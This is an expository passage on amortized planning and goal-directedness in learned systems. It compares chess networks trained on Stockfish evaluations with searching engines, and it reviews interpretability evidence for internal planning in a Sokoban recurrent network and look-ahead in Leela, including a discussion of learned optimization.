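The amortization gap over the training speeds is 1. A more flexible rule would reduce this gap but could still be wrong at speed 6. If a wet road doubles every best distance, a direct optimizer with an updated simulator finds the new distances, while the rule still gives 15 at speed 4, where the car now needs 32.

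A program can also combine the two methods by simulating only the rule's answer and the distances one unit on either side of it. This program finds the best distance at all four training speeds, using three simulations for each.

AlphaGo similarly used its policy network to suggest moves worth searching. David Silver and colleagues, who introduced AlphaGo in 2016, also tested the network without any search. After further training by self-play, the network alone won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

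### A transformer trained on engine evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this approach could go in chess. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor.

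They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. The networks had 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. To play, the program uses the network to rate every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It compares about 30 alternatives per move, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

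Memorization can't explain how well this works. Only 14.7 percent of the positions in a set of new games also appeared in the training data, and most of those came from the opening. In a tournament among programs, the three networks reached ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. The table compares the largest with other programs in the same tournament:

| Program | Network picks a move | Network rates each move or resulting position | With search |
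|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | | 2299 | |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | | | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | | 2935 |

AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same method. Both learned by playing against themselves. A search of 400 simulations adds 693 points to the rating of AlphaZero's move-picking network and 566 to Leela's.

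The transformer is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, and this difference reflects the amortization gap. By the Elo formula, the transformer would score about 8.5 percent of the points in games against that version.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that term in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They note that online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. The rating against people is based on 174 games, and the same network reached only 2299 against other programs on Lichess.

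The network also has weaknesses that a searching program wouldn't have. Its only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and let the opponent claim a draw. It also sometimes fails to finish games it has already won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, whether it took three moves or five, so the network may switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetitions. When the network gave its five best moves winning chances above 99 percent, they also let Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, so the network's playing-strength ratings include a little help from an engine.

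### Stronger networks since then

By 2026 other networks had overtaken this one. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. It learned from games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move, imitating how Leela divided that search among the possible moves. When it plays its preferred move, it reaches 2374 on the scale that Ruoss and colleagues used, with 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move. The older transformer needs about 427 billion operations, 56 times as many, to reach 2299. If the new network instead rates the position after each legal move, it reaches 2466. The title of *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also calls this network grandmaster-level, but Miłosz and colleagues point out that, apart from blitz on Lichess,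 the only reported games against people are five against a player rated 2100.

Search remains useful despite these results. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that looking even one move ahead still beats taking a move directly from a network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with full search, although these are on a different scale.

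Miłosz and colleagues measured how the new network's accuracy depends on how far ahead the solution lies. Without search, it solved 99.9 percent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6 percent with a checkmate in three and 58 percent with a checkmate in five. They then trained the network to win more games against itself, still without search. Accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77 to about 81 percent, and the best version gained about 17 rating points, though they attribute part of this small gain to having picked the best of many versions. Another copy, which they trained only on puzzles, solved the most puzzles but lost 258 rating points.

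### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much longer training can reduce the search needed during play. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He then varied how much the networks searched when choosing a move. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play at the same strength with about 15 times less computation during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

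This surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training. He explains that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the moves in all the positions that might come up.

We can use his figure to find the cheapest mix. Let *T* be the computation spent on training, *S* the computation per move and *m* the number of moves that the system will ever play. At constant strength, *S* is proportional to *T*^−1.18, because log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18. The total, *T* + *mS*, is then lowest when

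*T* ≈ 1.18 × *mS*.

So training should take slightly more computation than choosing all the moves. If the system has to play 1,000 times as many moves, the mix that uses the least total computation has about 24 times as much training and about a 42nd as much search per move. A system that will play only a few games should therefore search a lot on each move, while one that will play millions should rely mostly on its training.

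Counting the logarithm of computing time gives a different answer. If each doubling counts as one bit, ten times as much training adds 3.3 bits and the smaller search it allows saves 3.9, so more training lowers the total until there is no search left to remove. Kosoy's measure weights precomputation and computation per step separately, so it would favor search if a doubling of training counted for more than 1.18 times as much as a doubling of computation in play.

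The exchange rate comes from one small game and may differ in chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work on Connect Four and Pentago that found a similar relation between training computation and strength, but that relation doesn't measure how much search the training replaces.

### Weights against "win at chess"

The weights of a network are a very long, direct description of its behavior. At 32 bits each, the 270 million parameters of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network take 8.6 × 10^9 bits, about a gigabyte. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but it needs a planner. The table compares the network with two planners, an exhaustive one and Stockfish. The exhaustive planner works backward through all legal positions, with the same assumptions as in the section on Kosoy's measure. The figures for Stockfish are based on an assumed program size of 50 megabytes and an assumed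 processor speed of 10^10 operations per second.

| | Network | Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per move | Exhaustive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 8.6 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^8 | 10^4 |
| Operations for one move | 4.3 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^10 | 10^50 |
| Time for one move | 0.057 seconds | 1.5 seconds | far longer than the age of the universe |

If only length counts, the goal with the exhaustive planner scores better by a factor of almost a million. It also scores better under Levin complexity, because 10^50 operations add only 166 bits.

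The network chooses a move about 27 times as fast as Stockfish, but only because it runs on a chip that does a huge number of multiplications at once. It does nearly 30 times as many operations as Stockfish, so by that count Stockfish uses less computation, even though it searches. But Leela's newer network uses only 7.6 billion operations, about half of Stockfish's estimated total.

Counting training time changes the conclusion again. Stockfish needed 7.7 × 10^8 seconds, or 24 years, to label the training data. The network saves about 1.5 seconds per move, so it has to play around 520 million moves, or 13 million games, to make up for the labeling time. Training then added about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, assuming that learning from an example takes three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it. Stockfish also needs some precomputation, though less, because its developers had to train the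 small network it uses to evaluate positions.

A program can also reproduce the network by repeating its training, if it contains the human games, Stockfish and the training code, and the random choices are fixed. At 5 bits per move, 530 million positions take about 2.7 × 10^9 bits, which would make this program about a third as long as the weights. The weights would be shorter than the program if they could be rounded to 8 bits each without changing the moves. A network that learned entirely by playing against itself needs no human games, so its training program could be far shorter than its weights. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is then low, however many parameters it has, and the weights are the better description only if the measure also counts running time.

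However, none of the planners in the table reproduces the network's moves. In a smaller experiment, a network with 9 million parameters chose Stockfish's best move in 63 percent of test positions. If the largest network agreed with Stockfish equally often, an observer who has Stockfish would need about 2.7 bits per move to record when the network chose a different move and which one it chose. Without Stockfish, she would need 4.9 bits to identify one of 30 moves. The corrections to Stockfish would take fewer bits than the weights for the first 3 billion moves, or almost 80 million games. To describe the whole policy, she needs the weights or the training program. "Win at chess" is therefore a good short summary of any record an observer is likely to see, although it describes a better player than the network.

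### Does the network want to win?

Orseau and colleagues used AlphaGo's policy network as their example of a system that one should describe by its goal. The argument applies equally well to chess networks. An observer who expects a chess network to beat a weaker opponent will usually be right, even in positions no one has seen before, without doing any of the network's arithmetic.

The opposing argument is that the planning happened during training and the network can't repeat it. If the rules or the goal change, a planner can work out new moves, while the network can only apply what it has learned. The straight-line braking rule fails on a wet road for the same reason.

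Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this. They trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer on the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected, but only to name Stockfish's best move. They then had it play two variants of chess. In Chess960 the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, and the goal is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything. The network played 500 games of each kind against engines that had been weakened to different levels:

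| Game | Legal moves | Rating compared with the level-2 engine | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | +115 | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | −124 | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | −360 | 6th | 1178 |

The network mostly followed the rules in Horde, but it played badly. Mészáros and colleagues point out that it did better as Black, with the new goal, than as White, with the usual goal but only pawns. This is weak evidence that it adapted to the new goal, because Black won 58 percent of all games in the tournament. (They report 76 wins as Black, but their table implies 45, and 76 is the total for both colors.)

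The poor results in Horde also don't show that the network lacks a goal, because a system can plan toward a goal that it has no way of changing. The network's only input is the board, so nobody can tell it that the goal has changed. Ordinary Stockfish certainly plans, but it can't play Horde because checkmate is built into it. Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version whose programmers had added the variant's rules.

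Chess960 is a better test of whether the network depends on familiar positions, since the goal stays the same and the pieces move as usual. The network's rating fell by 239 points relative to the level-2 engine, which searches in the same way from any starting position. Its rating on Lichess didn't fall, probably because human players can't use the openings they have memorized either. So the network's skill depends partly on familiar positions but doesn't disappear without them. This network is much weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues tested, which may play better in new positions.

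The network's mistakes in ordinary chess are more informative about what it is doing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move an earlier Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles the middle layers favored the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. Nearly half of the 8,648 cases they analyzed in detail were forced checkmates. When they adjusted the network's internal activity to reduce its preference for safety, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

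The same network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 percent of these cases, that estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. If we say that the network wants to win, we have to explain these choices as mistakes.

Another short description is that the network plays whatever a strong searching program would probably play. This accounts for its preference for safe moves, which are right in most positions but wrong in the rare ones that call for a sacrifice. It also fits the network's trouble with finishing won games. A player who cares only about the probability of winning might be indifferent between checkmate in three moves and in five, but would consider the risk of failing to carry out the plan later. The network's training data left out this risk because positions were rated as if Stockfish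 would play the rest of the game.

On this description, the goal belongs to the program that the network imitates. This makes no difference when predicting who wins an ordinary game. It matters more in unusual positions, where an observer who thinks the network wants to win will expect too much skill. If she thinks it imitates a searching program, she has reason to check whether the training data contained anything similar. Self-play training blurs the distinction, since Miłosz and colleagues adjusted their network to win games against itself, though the changes were small.

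### Which kind of system does training favor?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked the related question of when training produces a system that itself searches for good outputs, using an objective represented inside it. They argued that pressure toward short programs favors learned search, because a compact search procedure can replace a long list of responses, while pressure toward speed favors stored heuristics, because search takes more computation when the system runs. They also expected search to be more likely when a system has to deal with many different situations, since stored responses have to cover them all.

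This matches the tradeoff between planners and tables in the rook endgame, except that chess networks are limited in both memory and computation. A network with 270 million parameters can't store an answer for each of about 10^44 positions. It also can't search exhaustively. If examining a position took 1,000 operations, Leela's newer network could examine 7.6 million positions per move. A checkmate in three takes five moves, counting both players, which allows about 24 million possible sequences. A checkmate in five allows around 2 × 10^13. The network still solves 92.6 percent of the mate-in-three puzzles and 58 percent of the mate-in-five puzzles, so it must have learned which possibilities to ignore.

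This suggests one reply to Hubinger and colleagues, that a system can use both search and heuristics. In AlphaZero, a network picks out promising moves and a search checks them. A trained network might do something similar internally and follow only a few forcing lines.

Another reply is that training may not favor short programs very strongly. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the size of each network in advance, so a network gained nothing by leaving parameters unused. With enough data, larger networks also played better. If training favors simplicity, it does so indirectly, by favoring solutions that are easy to find, which need not be the shortest.

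A feedforward network might also search across its layers, with each layer looking a little further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues found that at a fixed number of parameters, networks with more layers generally played better, up to about 16 layers. Search across layers could explain this, but deeper networks are also often better at recognizing patterns. Sandmann and colleagues did find signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network, even in puzzles where it went on to choose the wrong move.

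One test for planning is to give a system more time and see whether it chooses better moves. Stockfish does choose better moves with more time, but the test doesn't work on a feedforward network, which does a fixed amount of computation per move.

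## A puzzle-solving network that plans in its own steps

A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so unlike a feedforward network it can keep computing while its input stays the same. Researchers can therefore test whether extra computing time helps it. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban on boards of any size is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, as are the planning problems that Bylander studied.

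### The network and its training

Earlier systems for such puzzles usually searched with a model of the environment or had an architecture that copied a planning algorithm. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network made of standard parts could learn to plan without either. Their network combines convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every square of the board, with memory cells that carry information from one move to the next. The best version has three such layers and runs through them three times per move, and each run is called a tick.

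The network learned from rewards alone, without a simulator of the game. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost a little with every step. It trained on 900,000 ten-by-ten levels with four boxes each. After a billion steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels from the same generator. A deep feedforward network solved 96 percent, a recurrent network whose memory had no map-like layout solved 74 percent, and a network that imitates a planning algorithm solved 56 percent.

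Guez and colleagues also made harder sets by keeping only levels that a trained network had failed ten times. A version with nine layers and one tick per move solved 80 percent of the hardest set in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent but took 10 hours.

### Extra time before the first move

To see whether the networks could use more time, Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The share solved rose by about 5 percentage points, but the recurrent network without a map-like memory didn't improve. They proposed benefiting from extra time as one of three behavioral signs of planning, along with coping with new situations and learning from little data. They deliberately defined planning by behavior because they doubted that a definition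 should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, but more than 16 steps made it slightly worse. In the levels it solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

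The network also takes extra time without being forced to. Sometimes the player walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of them in the first five steps. Several checks suggest that the loops give the network time to plan:

- Six free thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early loops.
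- When the experimenters replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more often, while the total time it spent in loops or standing still barely changed.

### Reading the plan and changing it

A network could improve with time without having a plan, so researchers looked inside with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them guide its actions. The paper's probes predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step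 onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on another 1,000. They did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed something that a simple classifier couldn't read from the board. When the player stood still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions kept improving. Pictures of the decoded plans show routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network abandoning a route that turned out to be blocked. In the 2024 study, a similar probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

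Prediction alone doesn't show that the network uses the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. They changed its internal activity to represent "never" on the short route and a step along the long one. They made 25 levels for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, and tested each in eight rotated or mirrored versions, or 200 of each type. As a control, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route:

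| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, control | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one untrained probe to another. The box result in layer 1 is therefore weak evidence, but most of the other results are hard to explain unless the network acts on the plan.

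The network is also easier to influence on handmade levels than on ordinary ones. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a box in 24,000 cases, and the network followed the change in 49 percent of them. In many of the other cases, the new direction would have made the level unsolvable. When they counted a success if the network followed any alternative direction that didn't obviously make the level unsolvable, the figure rose to 82.5 percent. Changing the player's planned path had much less effect.

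Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the 96 grids of numbers in the network's memory, 59 store paths. Each path grid has a direction, and a high number on a square means that the player or a box will leave that square in that direction. Erasing the values these 59 grids carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5 points, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path grids lowered it by 41.3.

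The weights between the grids show how a plan develops. Some weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the path until the bad section disappears. If two paths push the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same parts in four other trained networks. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

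It is less clear whether this counts as search. The 2024 study concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search, because it found no sign that the network assigns values to rival plans and picks the best. The 2025 study describes the numbers in the path grids as similar to such values and calls the network a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself optimizes. However, these numbers don't record how long a route is. The network prefers short routes because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network selects among alternatives, but part of its criterion lies in the timing of the process, so the whole goal isn't written down in one place.

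### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network gets several ticks per move, but a network that runs only once per move can also work out future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the Leela network in which Sandmann and colleagues later found overridden winning moves. Jenner's team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't.

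They then ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original position. In the tenth layer, the square that mattered most was the one where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there lowered the odds of the correct move enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 13 percent. Replacing it at the most important of the other squares would have lowered that chance only to about 37 percent. Blocking the one connection that carries information from this landing square to the square of the immediate move also had a large effect in more than 10 percent of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's move after the reply with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

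The puzzles are hard, and Leela solves all of them, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this with 609 puzzles. Corrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the alternative, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The effects depended strongly on the type of position.

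Even clear evidence that the network looks ahead isn't enough to predict which move it will play. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 63 percent of the puzzles where the network overrode a winning move, that move was still its first choice just before the last step of the last layer.

### When the planner is the mechanism

As in the chess examples, the observer can supply a planner along with the goal in Sokoban. According to the 2024 study, an ordinary search program takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long and runs on a processor that does 10^10 operations per second. It needs up to 9 × 10^12 operations, which add 43 bits under *Kt*. The network's weights take about 41 million bits, so the search program has a far lower total. But it finds the shortest solutions, so it doesn't reproduce the network's loops and mistakes.

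If the network plans, its behavior can also be described by a goal plus the network's own method of extending and pruning paths. This description reproduces the behavior and takes as long to run as the network, because it performs the same steps. Counting running time therefore can't decide between this description and the weights. Only length can, and the description is shorter if it leaves out details of the weights that don't affect the moves. Nobody has written a complete description of this kind, since 21 of the 96 grids remain unexplained.

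The remaining alternative to the planner is a lookup table, which would be faster. The 64 inner squares of a level allow 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, arrangements of walls, without counting the positions of the boxes. If only one arrangement in a thousand allows a solvable puzzle, a table still needs more than 10^16 bits. Judging by its number of weights, the network does about 1.3 × 10^8 multiplications per move, so its total under KT is around 2 × 10^8. This is less than the table's total, even though KT counts every step as a full bit.

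Goals are short to state but slow to predict from, while longer descriptions can be faster to use. Whether this conflict arises therefore depends on whose planner the observer uses. If the system searches and the observer describes that search, the description of the goal and planner is also the one that runs directly. Stockfish's program is already such a description.

Adam Shimi, who co-wrote a review of work on goal-directedness, suggested that when a system has an internal mechanism that pursues a goal, a simple model can predict it better than the intentional stance, because the optimization has a simple explanation. The Sokoban network partly supports this. In winding corridors that fill a square board, it succeeds on boards up to 15 squares wide and fails on larger ones, however long it runs. An observer who knows only that its goal is to put the boxes on the targets would expect it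 to succeed on the larger boards too, since the route is obvious, while one who knows that its planned paths fade with distance would expect it to fail at some size.

Predicting a move with the simple model takes about as much arithmetic as running the network, though, whereas an observer can tell at once from the goal that the network will probably solve an ordinary level. Shimi also assumes that the optimization is simple, and nobody has a comparably short account of how Leela looks ahead.

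He also argued that a maze solver with good heuristics and one that searches systematically behave alike in the mazes that someone has tested, but not in every maze. This is a reason to test systems in unusual situations, as the experimenters did with the corridors.

### Is thinking time a sign of optimization?

A numerical solver also gets more accurate with more time. For example, a program can calculate how much a quantity grows in one year when it grows continuously at a rate of 100 percent a year. The exact factor is about 2.718. Dividing the year into 10 steps gives 2.594, and 1,000 steps give 2.717. The program follows a single chain of calculations and compares no alternatives, so the improvement isn't evidence of a goal.

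Newton's method for finding square roots is a harder case. To find the square root of 2, it starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. Each step brings *x*² closer to 2, which one could call its criterion. It can also stop once the error is small enough, so it takes longer when the guess is bad, as the Sokoban network does when its plan is poor. If this makes it an optimizer, it optimizes only a number, and the method doesn't represent what anyone will do with the result.

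Some systems with goals don't improve with more time. The program that generates the rook-endgame table plans toward checkmate, but after it has analyzed every position, more time can't improve its moves. A feedforward network trained on Sokoban in the 2024 study contains a plan that a probe reads about as accurately as the recurrent network's. It solves 59 percent of medium levels but has no way to use extra time. The recurrent network solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps and fails it with 32 or more.

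Reading off a feedforward network's answer after each layer doesn't distinguish planning from other gradual calculation, so it isn't enough to extend the test to these networks. Sandmann and colleagues did this with Leela, whose rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 2268 after the last. But a network that labels photographs would probably also give better answers in later layers.

In Sokoban, the extra time stops the network from making early pushes that can't be undone, and it helps more on levels with longer solutions. We would expect both effects if the network used the time to work out the consequences of its moves, and the probes and interventions support that explanation. Without that evidence, the improvement would show only that the network hadn't finished computing.

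In principle, the improvement after waiting doesn't show even that the network does extra work while the player stands still. Someone could record the network's responses to every possible history, including those in which the player stands still for six steps, and store them in a table like Block's. The table would also solve more levels after six steps of waiting, but it would do no more work during those steps than in any other lookup.
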